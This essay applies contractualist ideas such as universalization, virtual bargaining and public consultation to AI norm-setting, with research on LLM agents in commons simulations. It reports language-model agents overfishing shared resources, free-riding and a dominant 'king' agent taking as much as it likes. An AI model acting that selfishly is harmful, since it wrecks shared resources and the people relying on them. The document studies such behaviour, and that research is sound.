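Universalization means judging an act by what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. It requires much less information than a bargaining formula, which needs a score for every person under every norm. A designer only has to know how many people want to do the act and what would follow if they all did.

Suppose 20 people fish in a village lake that can bear a loss of 100 fish a day. Each takes 4 a day, for a total of 80. A shop starts selling a hook that doubles a catch, and a villager called John wants one. If he alone switches, the total rises to 84 and nobody is worse off. If only John and two others want the hook, and all three feel free to use it, the village takes 17 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 92 fish, which is still within the limit. If all 20 want it and feel free to use it, the total is 20 × 8 = 160, which is over the limit. John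 may use the hook when only three people want it, but not when all 20 do, even if he knows that none of his neighbours will actually buy one.

Confidences work similarly. One person repeating a secret hardly changes whether Ruth will confide again next year, but nobody would confide if everyone who heard a secret felt free to repeat it. Asking what would happen if everyone did it is less hypothetical for software than for John, because a manufacturer that installs the same rule in a million home assistants decides how all of them will act.

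### Kant, Habermas and total welfare

Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could also will as a law for everyone. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test. If everyone who needed money made such promises, lenders would stop lending, and the borrower's promise would no longer get him the money he wanted. Habermas's (U) also concerns what happens when everyone follows a norm, but the test is whether each person affected could accept the consequences.

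Psychologists have tested a version that uses total welfare. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, give the probability that someone will judge an act acceptable as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here nᵢ is the number of people who would do the act if they felt morally free to, and U(n) is total welfare when n people do it. The number τ sets how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β is a general leaning towards yes or no. With τ = 1 and β = 0, the probability is 50% if universal permission leaves welfare unchanged, and 12% if it lowers welfare by 2 units.

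Adding up everyone's welfare can obscure one person's loss. If the three hooks in the first village emptied the only stretch of bank that a disabled villager can reach, the village would still take 92 fish and total welfare might well rise, but she would have a strong objection. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* classifies universalization as contractualist reasoning because it resembles working out what everyone could agree to. The resemblance is closest when overuse hurts everyone alike, as it does when a lake collapses. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether people ask which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to.

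### Do people reason this way?

Levine and colleagues focused on threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook becomes available. A few people can use it safely, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. An ordinary calculation of consequences therefore permits him to use it, whether or not the others would like to use it too.

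The American participants, whom the researchers recruited on Mechanical Turk, judged whether John's act was acceptable:

| Participants | Comparison | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 608 | Nobody else wants the hook / everyone does | 76% / 44% |
| 250 | No number of hooks harms the fish / more than five destroy them | 93% / 51% |
| 556, across two stories | John runs a tour boat: low interest / high interest | 71% / 42% |

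In the second comparison, the other villagers refused the hook for the same reasons in both versions, so participants were not simply copying a local norm. In the tour-boat story, the new product is a motor oil that kills the fish if too many people use it. John sells rides, so he would still profit if everyone used it. Kant's test prohibits an act only if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone did it, and John's would not, but many participants condemned it anyway. They were considering the fishermen's interests, which is closer to (U).

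In a further study, Levine and colleagues varied both the threshold and the number of interested people, and asked each of 350 participants about six different numbers. 55% of participants always accepted John's act, and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the lake would collapse. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to this last group. It fitted better with welfare ratings from a separate group of participants than with an idealised curve (AIC 609 against 621; lower is better). The close fit is therefore evidence about how roughly a quarter of the participants reasoned. Across the studies, the researchers also excluded 34% to 50% of recruits for failing control questions, some of which checked that recruits believed nobody else would act.

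In another study, 191 children aged 4 to 11 heard about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to allow it when no other child wanted a stone. But 79% of the children who heard both versions gave the same answer to each, so the effect was small.

### Proving that lying is wrong

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote Kant's formula into Isabelle, a program that checks and searches for mathematical proofs. The system uses a deontic logic with conditional obligations and adds about 100 lines of code. In words, the main definitions are:

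```
maxim            in circumstances C, do act A for goal G
willing          whenever C holds, the agent does A
effective        G comes about if the agent wills the maxim,
                 and not otherwise
universalizable  the maxim can still be effective when everyone wills it
prohibited       any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable
```

Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reads Kant as forbidding maxims that would defeat their own goal if everyone adopted them. On an older reading, Kant forbids only maxims that would become impossible to follow. That would not rule out a mother killing her crying children in order to sleep, because killing is always possible. On Korsgaard's reading, the mother's maxim is forbidden because she must be alive to sleep, and she could not count on being alive if her own mother had been free to follow the same maxim.

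To prove that lying is wrong, Singh defined a lie as a deliberate falsehood that achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and assumed that if everyone lies about a statement, nobody will believe it. From these premises, Isabelle derived the prohibition on lying. It also proved that joking is permissible, because a joke can succeed without anyone believing it. Singh found that Kant's formula produced contradictions when applied to maxims whose circumstances already include the act, such as eating breakfast when one eats breakfast, and had to exclude them.

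The system passed all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kant, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. Singh used the tests to develop the system, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

A person still has to supply the maxim, the definitions and the relevant facts. For the household assistant, someone would have to write "when a resident confides in me, repeat it so that the others stay informed", and add that residents stop confiding when every assistant does this. Isabelle could then prove that the maxim defeats its own goal. A language model could draft these inputs today, but Isabelle would check only whether the verdict followed from the draft.

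### Language models sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested universalization on agents built from language models. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, preserved the resource for a full year in 53% of runs. Many models destroyed it in the first month.

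The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the program had calculated. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units, out of a possible 120.

That sentence gives agents a calculated number as well as a reason to think about everyone. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test with a few runs per model, and one result suggests that the number mattered. Without the sentence, GPT-4o agents preserved the lake for all 12 months but caught only 71 tons each on average. With it, they averaged 116 tons each. They fished more when warned against overfishing, which makes sense if they treated the number as a quota.

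With the sentence, GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full year with or without it. The wording of the scenario also mattered. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with a mathematically equivalent problem, household rubbish that the agents had to clear, nearly every model succeeded without the sentence.

Newer models have mixed records. In a similar game with four equally powerful agents, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) found that GPT-5 and o3 preserved the resource in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery with plenty for everyone. Only 52.5% of runs reached the end with nobody starving. The figure was 75% when agents could write and vote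 on their own laws, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, where each player profits by leaving others to contribute.

### Choosing the description

John's act can be described as using the new hook, using it on 17 July, or using it while being called John. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose which description to universalize. Singh discusses this difficulty under the name "tailoring objection": a maxim of lying for money "when my name is John Doe" passes the test because so few people could act on it that trust would survive.

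Suppose that in the village where everyone wants the hook, four people have small children and four have names beginning with J. The catch is 96 fish whether the rule lets only the parents use the hook or only the Js, so the size of the catch gives no reason to prefer either rule. A contractualist can still distinguish them, because a childless villager has some reason to accept an exception for feeding children but none to accept one for the Js. But this requires comparing people's objections, which universalization seemed to avoid.

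Singh suggests future systems could use rules of thumb or machine learning to find the morally relevant circumstances. A system that learned these from people's judgements would also learn those people's prejudices about which differences matter.

### Harmless acts that not everyone can do

If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but it isn't wrong to be a dentist. Levine and colleagues avoid condemning dentists by counting only the people who would do the act if they felt free to, and few people want to be dentists. Singh's definition has everyone adopt the maxim, so the user must write the exception into the maxim's circumstances. Critics of Kant similarly object that his test would forbid a man to marry a man, since there would be no children if all men did so. Kantians reply that the man's maxim is really to marry the person he loves.

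Counting interested people can make the test too strict. If all 20 villagers want the hook, the test forbids it to everyone, even though the lake could bear five hooks. If each villager used the hook one day in four, five would use it each day and the catch would be exactly 100, but someone has to think of this rota before anyone can test it. Curvo and colleagues' agents discussed taking turns at clearing rubbish, but never at fishing.

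Identical AI agents have particular trouble dividing tasks. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect balls without communicating, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness turned off, the agents never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because they kept choosing the same ball. If each asked "what if we both took this one?", both would have a reason to leave it. The agents did much better when Yuan and colleagues prompted each to divide the work for the whole team and then take the share that matched its role.

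Sometimes universalization shows that no equal rule works, but it doesn't identify who should go without. In Rehm's harshest fishery, the lake can eventually supply only 28 units a round, but its five agents need 7 each. If everyone takes 7, the lake collapses, and if everyone takes less, everyone starves unless they have savings. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but usually voted them down.

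### When other people break the rule

Universalization means imagining a world where everyone follows the same rule, but people have to act in a world where some do not. Suppose six villagers already use the new hook. The catch is 104 fish, so the lake is in decline. If John doesn't use the hook, he catches four fewer fish a day, and that doesn't save the lake.

Piatti and colleagues gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a norm, then added a selfish newcomer. Only 33% of these runs lasted the year, compared with 53% for ordinary groups. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Persuasion is harder when one party has more power. When Borah let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much as it liked, GPT-5 went from preserving the resource in every run to never preserving it. Selfishness can also spread by imitation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour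 of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who copied whichever AI strategies earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare fell.

The standard example is a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so Kant's formula seems to forbid the lie. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is concealing his purpose, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar. A proof in the theorem prover Isabelle shows that this maxim is permissible, given Korsgaard's assumptions about what the murderer believes. Korsgaard accepts that her argument fails if the murderer announces his purpose, in which case she thinks one should refuse to answer.

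A designer can make the norm depend on what other people do, for example "keep to the old hook unless more than five others have switched". If nobody has switched and everyone follows this norm, the lake is protected. If six have switched, the same norm lets the other 14 join them, and the lake dies. Whether the norm is safe therefore depends on how many people have already switched, so the designer has to test it at several levels of compliance with the old norm.

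The same gap appears with the household's duty to tell a speaker when a confidence has leaked. If every assistant kept every confidence, nobody would need that duty, so imagining perfect compliance gives no reason to include it. Ines needs it because an assistant might repeat what she said.

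## Predicting what absent people would agree to

Virtual bargaining, or imagining a negotiation among absent parties, is useful when following a norm would lead to a bad result and nobody can reach the people affected in time. Suppose Ruth collapses in the kitchen and a paramedic asks the home assistant whether she takes any medication. Ruth once told the assistant in confidence that she takes antidepressants. The household norm forbids it to reveal a confidence unless another resident is in danger, so it may not answer. But if Ruth and the assistant had discussed this beforehand, she would almost certainly have wanted the paramedic to know. Whether she would also want the assistant to phone her mother is much harder to predict.

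### Coordinating without talking

The idea began as an explanation of how people coordinate when they cannot communicate. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, consider games in which two players choose separately and do well only if their choices match. Suppose one option pays them 10 and 1, and the other pays them 5 each. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own choice, so the standard theory does not predict which one they will reach. Both players choose the even option, although its total is lower, because they know the second player would never accept the uneven split in an open negotiation. The Nash product, which Misyak and Chater provisionally use to rate bargains, is also higher for the even option (5 × 5 = 25, compared with 10 × 1 = 10).

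A virtual bargain does not have to be an equilibrium. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, but a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 40. Misyak and Chater add a third move, in which a player gives up 1 to cooperate with a boobytrap that leaves any defector with a loss of 100. The only equilibrium is still for both to defect, because plain cooperation always earns 1 more than setting a trap. But two players who could talk would agree to set traps and get 29 each, and neither could exploit the other. They could do better by setting the trap at random about one time in 14. A defector would then average (13 × 40 − 100) / 14 = 30, no more than a cooperator gets. When Misyak and Chater had people play the game, their choices fitted virtual bargaining well and did not match the equilibrium.

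An imagined bargain also reflects any imbalance of power between the parties. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a gangster and his frightened sidekick. If the gangster hands the sidekick a stolen watch, the sidekick assumes he is only being shown it and gives it back, but if the sidekick hands it to the gangster, the gangster keeps it. Both have correctly predicted what they would agree to if they bargained, even if the sidekick is poor and needs the watch more.

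### The stranger's offer

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether people use virtual bargaining to decide when someone may break a rule. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Normally only an owner may do that, but the neighbour might be delighted to allow it for a share of a million dollars.

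The stranger offered $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, or threatened to kill Hank's son. The requests ranged from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house. Each of 360 Mechanical Turk participants saw one of the offers or the threat, judged ten requests, and said how much Hank would owe his neighbour in each case. Another 100 people estimated the least an owner would accept to allow each request.

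In an earlier paper, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, express the prediction as a formula for the probability that someone will judge the act acceptable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × compensation)))

Here compensation is what the neighbour would demand, β raises that figure to cover trouble and hurt feelings, and γ sets how sharply judgements change as the offer grows. Suppose the neighbour would want $5,000, β is 2 and γ is 0.001 per dollar. An offer of $10,000 then gives a probability of 50%, $12,000 gives 88% and $8,000 gives 12%. Nobody knows exactly what this neighbour would demand, so the researchers use the 90th percentile of the amounts people named, which leaves one neighbour in ten who would want more.

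The rival explanations make different predictions:

| Account | Larger offer makes it more acceptable | Greater damage makes it less acceptable | What Hank owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | No | No | – |
| Lenient rule | No | Yes | – |
| Greatest total benefit | Yes | Yes | Any amount, or half the money |
| Hank's own concern for others | Yes | Yes | The cost of the damage, or the whole offer if it is too small |
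| Agreement | Yes | Yes | Any of the amounts in the last two rows that the neighbour might settle for |

Acceptability rose with the offer and fell with the damage, so neither rule-based account fits the overall results. The payments clustered around half the money, the cost of the damage, and the whole offer when it was less than that cost. Only the agreement account predicts all three clusters. But 59.7% of participants rejected every request they saw, as a strict rule would require. Among 123 participants who did not, both the offer and the damage still affected acceptability.

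Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the people who always refused may also have been bargaining, but with an imagined neighbour who would be outraged however much Hank paid. They propose testing this by telling participants that the neighbour would be happy to take the money but is out of town. Someone following a strict rule would still refuse.

A mixture of the two outcome-based accounts could also produce the three clusters of payments, so a second study separated them. Hank picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house without being able to contact him first. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody else painted by mistake. If Hank simply cares about other people's losses, he has as much reason to pay Carol as Steve. If he wants the greatest total benefit, he should give the money to charity. The 163 participants who passed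 the control questions chose the most acceptable action:

| What Hank should do | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay only Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and pay both Steve and Carol | 10.4% |
| Accept and keep the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and pay only Carol | 0% |

This is strong evidence against both outcome-based accounts, but a rule that people must pay for damage they cause would also favour Steve over Carol. The amounts in the earlier paper are harder to explain with that rule. When Hank had painted his neighbour's house for the money, many participants wanted an even split. When the house had been painted by accident and Hank's million had nothing to do with it, most who wanted him to help suggested only enough to repaint it. The neighbour's power to refuse the deal explains why he should get half a million dollars, which a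 rule about damage doesn't.

In the last two studies, some participants read that the neighbour was very reasonable and would probably agree, while others read that he was very unreasonable and would probably refuse even if he thought he would be better off. The first of these studies, with 145 participants, was inconclusive. A repeat with 582 participants found clear evidence that people were more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable.

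These participants used predicted rather than idealised acceptance. Scanlon's test depends on whether the neighbour had a good reason to object, and a reputation for stubbornness is not one. An assistant that copied the participants would protect stubborn people more than easy-going ones, so Marek could get it to guard his secrets better by losing his temper whenever it repeated one.

### When people bother to bargain

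Imagining a negotiation takes effort. Resource-rational contractualism implies that people should make that effort mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences, and otherwise use easier methods. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* with a case that people could judge either by a standard rule or by working out what two people would agree to.

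Their probabilistic model allows for three kinds of participant. About a third always followed the rule, about a third always bargained, and about a third followed the rule when the stakes were low and bargained when they were high. So roughly one person in three bargains when the stakes are low, and two in three when they are high. A model in which the third group did the reverse did not fit the data.

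Only the middle group behaves as the theory predicts, although the other two are consistent with the methods it describes. The split also means that an assistant that always bargained would use a method that a third of people do not, however accurately it predicted the result. This hardly matters in Ruth's case, because so much is at stake and the answer is so clear. It matters more if the assistant makes exceptions to the norm for minor matters such as the washing-up.

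### Whether people simulate anything

People may not need to imagine a negotiation to reach the answer it would have produced. Misyak and Chater say their own theory predicts choices from how good each bargain is, but leaves open how players arrive at it. *Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process* (2026), a commentary on resource-rational contractualism, accepts the contractualist view but rejects the idea that people simulate bargaining.

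André, Debove and colleagues (2022) describe one way this could happen. They suppose that natural selection favoured people who appeared to be good cooperative partners. Such people have to weigh the immediate gain from each interaction against its effect on their reputation. In a simple two-player model, evolution leads them to maximise a generalised form of the Nash product. A person with such instincts would feel that half a million dollars was fair without imagining what the neighbour would say.

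The most direct evidence of simulation comes from 24 people whom Levine and colleagues asked to explain in their own words what Hank should do while his neighbour was away on holiday. Of these, 74% said he should take the money, and 61% of that group mentioned paying the neighbour without being prompted. They may have imagined a negotiation, but an instinct for fair shares would explain their answers equally well. Later, 76% thought Hank and his neighbour would reach agreement, but the researchers had first told them to imagine a phone call between the two.

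*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies to 27 commentaries together, using them to revise the theory and clarify its limits. The theory could do without simulation, because it already includes rules and other shortcuts. It would be harder to keep the explanation of why some of Trujillo and colleagues' participants changed their answers when the stakes rose, since that explanation depends on their switching to a more laborious method.

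If people do simulate negotiations, they probably do it badly. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that negotiators overestimate the strength of their arguments, the fairness of their positions and how far others will agree with them. Some of these misunderstandings persist even after a real negotiation. Hank, for example, might persuade himself that his neighbour never liked the lawn and would welcome the bleach.

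Mullen and Bauman also note that people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair. A forecast based only on outcomes leaves out this effect. Ines might accept a norm if the household heard her out first, but refuse it if the assistant announced that it had predicted her agreement.

### Language models as stand-ins

*How could we make a social robot?* observes that a psychologist can treat virtual bargaining as a simulation of real bargaining without explaining how real bargaining works, but a robot's designer has to supply a theory of it. Even the sale of a single object is hard to model when neither side knows what the other would pay or accept. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in economics shows that in such cases no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every mutually beneficial sale without an outside subsidy. Knowing that two people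 would benefit from a deal is therefore not enough to predict that they would make it.

Language models offer a way round the missing theory. A designer can give a model information about a person and have it answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises another team's results from the same year, in which the model had to answer questions that real participants had also answered:

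| What the model predicted | Information it had | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | Demographics | 0.74 |
| General Social Survey | Interview | 0.83 |
| General Social Survey | Interview and survey answers | 0.86 |
| Big Five personality test | – | 0.80 |
| Economic games | – | 0.66 |

"Normalised" means that the team divided the model's accuracy by how consistently each person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If Ruth repeats 80% of her answers and the model matches 66% of them, its normalised accuracy is about 0.83. This is a fair way to judge the model, since nobody could predict Ruth's random changes of mind, but an assistant that relies on the forecast will still get about a third of her answers wrong. Normalised accuracy was lowest for economic games, where people typically divide money or decide whether to cooperate, and which are the closest of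 the three tasks to agreeing on a norm.

Demographics alone give 0.74, so much of the accuracy requires little knowledge of the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality, having tested whether models could use a person's writing to answer a questionnaire as that person would. In many setups, the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. The average error could still be low, because most people are fairly close to average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person do not solve the problem.

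In a test of acceptability, the worst kind of error is failing to predict that someone would refuse a norm. Suppose 95 of 100 residents would accept a norm and five would refuse. A model that predicts "accept" for everybody is 95% accurate but misses every objector. Developers should therefore report how many of the real refusals a model predicted, separately from its overall accuracy.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that simulated respondents can match a population's overall answers without preserving individual answers or the differences between subgroups. Earlier research cited in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that models standing in for human participants can misportray identity groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. If the five objectors share a religion, a model could miss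 their objections by treating them as average residents. It could also miss that a sixth member disagrees with the other five if it treats her as typical of the religion.

Designers can also have several simulated people argue with one another, which looks closer to what Habermas wanted. In *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch*, Flechtner (2026) compared deliberation by humans and by language models and found that the procedures were comparable but the outcomes did not match. A transcript in which every simulated resident speaks and gives reasons is thus poor evidence of what the real residents would decide.

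### Predicting everyone at once

Even a model that is very accurate about individuals can be unreliable about whether everyone will accept a norm. Suppose it predicts that all 20 people in a larger house will accept one, and each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one person objects. To be 95% sure of all 20, the designer would need a model that was right about each person 99.7% of the time.

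Errors are rarely independent, and the chance that the model is right about everyone in the house depends heavily on how the errors are related. If they always occurred together, that chance would be 95%. If no two ever occurred together, it would be zero, because the 20 separate 5% chances of error add up to 100%, which means exactly one error would occur every time.

In practice, when a model misreads one person, it is likely to misread others who have something in common with them. Suppose four of the 20 speak a dialect that the model misunderstands, so it is right about all four or wrong about all four. If the other errors are independent, the chance of a perfect forecast rises to 0.95¹⁷, or 42%. The average number of errors is still one, but when the model is wrong about the dialect speakers, it misses four objections at once, and they probably have the same cause. Running the same model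 again, or having 20 copies of it play the residents, may repeat the mistake, so agreement among the copies should not count as 20 independent confirmations.

### Whether a predicted agreement binds anyone

In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies this objection to virtual bargaining. A real bargain may give people a reason to keep it, but in virtual bargaining no bargaining has taken place. Even if the prediction is correct and two players would have agreed on something, that gives neither of them a reason to do it, or to expect that the other will.

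Many ordinary people seem to share this doubt. In the study with 24 participants, 96% said that, as the neighbour, they would accept an even split after finding their house painted, but only 43% said there was an ethical way for Hank to take the offer.

Rawls answers the objection in *A Theory of Justice* by saying that the conditions behind the veil of ignorance are ones people already accept, or could be persuaded to accept, as fair conditions for choosing principles. The imagined agreement then shows them what follows from their own convictions, and they have reason to act on those whether or not anyone actually agreed. Scanlon can reply more directly, since he thinks morality rests on the reasons people have and not on an agreement. Dworkin could accept both replies and still say that the justification comes entirely from the reasons.

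Neither reply helps with predicted acceptance. Even if a forecast that Ruth would say yes is correct, she might say it under unfair conditions and without good reasons, as she did when she answered "agree" out of fear.

A more modest defence is that predicted agreement can justify an act without binding the absent person to anything. Doctors treat unconscious patients partly on the ground that the patients would want it, but the patients have not entered into a contract. On this view, Hank may owe his neighbour half the money, because his only excuse for painting the house was a predicted deal that included this payment. The neighbour owes Hank nothing, so he can turn down the half million and insist on having his old colour back.

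This seems the right way to treat Ruth's collapse. The assistant may tell the paramedic about the antidepressants because it has good reason to think she would agree and cannot ask her. When she recovers, she can still complain and tell it never to do that again. If she had given that instruction before she collapsed, the assistant could not set it aside merely because it predicted that she would have changed her mind.

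## Asking the affected people

Once Ruth has recovered, the others can ask her what she would accept instead of predicting it. They could ask whether she endorses a summary of the household's views, whether she thinks one value is wiser than another, or which rule she would choose if she didn't know how it would affect her. Agreement on one of these questions doesn't imply agreement on the others. Researchers have put all three kinds of question to hundreds or thousands of people.

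### Writing a statement for a group to endorse

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that mediates between people who disagree. It uses two language models. One drafts group statements from everyone's opinions, and the other predicts how each person would rank the drafts. For each statement it shows people, the system generates 16 drafts and selects one by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

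People then vote for real, usually in groups of five:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The Machine returns several statements, and everyone ranks them.
3. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
4. The Machine returns revised statements, and everyone ranks those.
5. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

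One question takes about 15 minutes. The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults. In one experiment, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and a promised bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this experiment left out the critiques. The Machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

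Across three larger sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after the critiques in between 64% and 68% of final choices. To test whether people just preferred whichever statement came last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a version of the Machine that had not seen the critiques. Participants ranked those lower. The critiques also increased the weight of minority opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

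Before and after the discussions, participants also said whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and one that splits three to two scores 20. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

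Most groups were still divided afterwards, even though their members tended to endorse the final statement. This is possible because a statement can describe a disagreement. Ines, Marek and Ruth could all endorse "we value confidentiality, but some of us would make an exception for danger", and that still wouldn't determine whether the assistant should warn Marek. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that someone may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully agreeing with it. Anyone using such a system to test a norm should therefore also ask participants whether they accept that the assistant will act on the statement.

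### From public votes to training principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rules that members of the public proposed. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

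The software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Like the Nash product, this score falls to zero if one side gets nothing, so the larger group cannot impose a statement that the smaller one rejects outright. But it protects only the groups the software finds, and the software may miss people who share an objection but vote differently on everything else. Suppose wheelchair users make up 3% of each group, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score would be 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94, close to the highest any statement received.

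The lowest score in the constitution was 0.723. A statement could pass with 99% support in one group and 74% in the other. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold to make the document comparable to Anthropic's existing constitution, not because they thought it represented enough agreement. The existing constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95.

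The researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Moderators had already removed some proposals, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. An agent that can send email does have the means, so the norm raises the same question as Marek's suspicion about the drunk driver next door. A consultation about chatbot responses therefore does not settle how agents may act.

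Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from Anthropic and one from the public. The models did equally well in language and mathematics tests. Human raters found them about equally helpful and rated the Anthropic model slightly more harmless, though that difference was barely significant. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which may reflect the public's request for a model that adapts to disabled people.

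On political questions, the public's model matched the opinions of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's model refusing more often to give an opinion. The result probably isn't a failure, because the public had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model will repeat fewer of the public's own views. People can want an assistant to follow a norm that they don't follow themselves, so comparing opinions is a poor test of whether they accept its norms.

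The project does not show that the finished model reflects what people voted for. Huang and colleagues describe no vote on the rewritten list, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted the following year that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

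### Asking which value is wiser

Statements that mean very little may also get broad support. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, cite a principle in the public constitution that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Almost anyone can agree to that, because it rules out nothing that anyone wants.

Their alternative starts with a particular situation. They asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to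 attend to. A chatbot following one card might look for ways to help the girl make her own choice, while a chatbot following another might look for people in her life with more experience.

Next, participants compared cards. GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that kind of situation only. The result is a moral graph, which in this trial had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow from a value counts for more if many arrows lead to that value. If people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's ranking.

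Ranking values by PageRank can give more influence to people with relevant experience. Participants who had had or considered an abortion wrote the "Informed Autonomy" card more often than any other. As more people took part, the card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89%, including people whose value had not won, thought their value was placed fairly on the graph.

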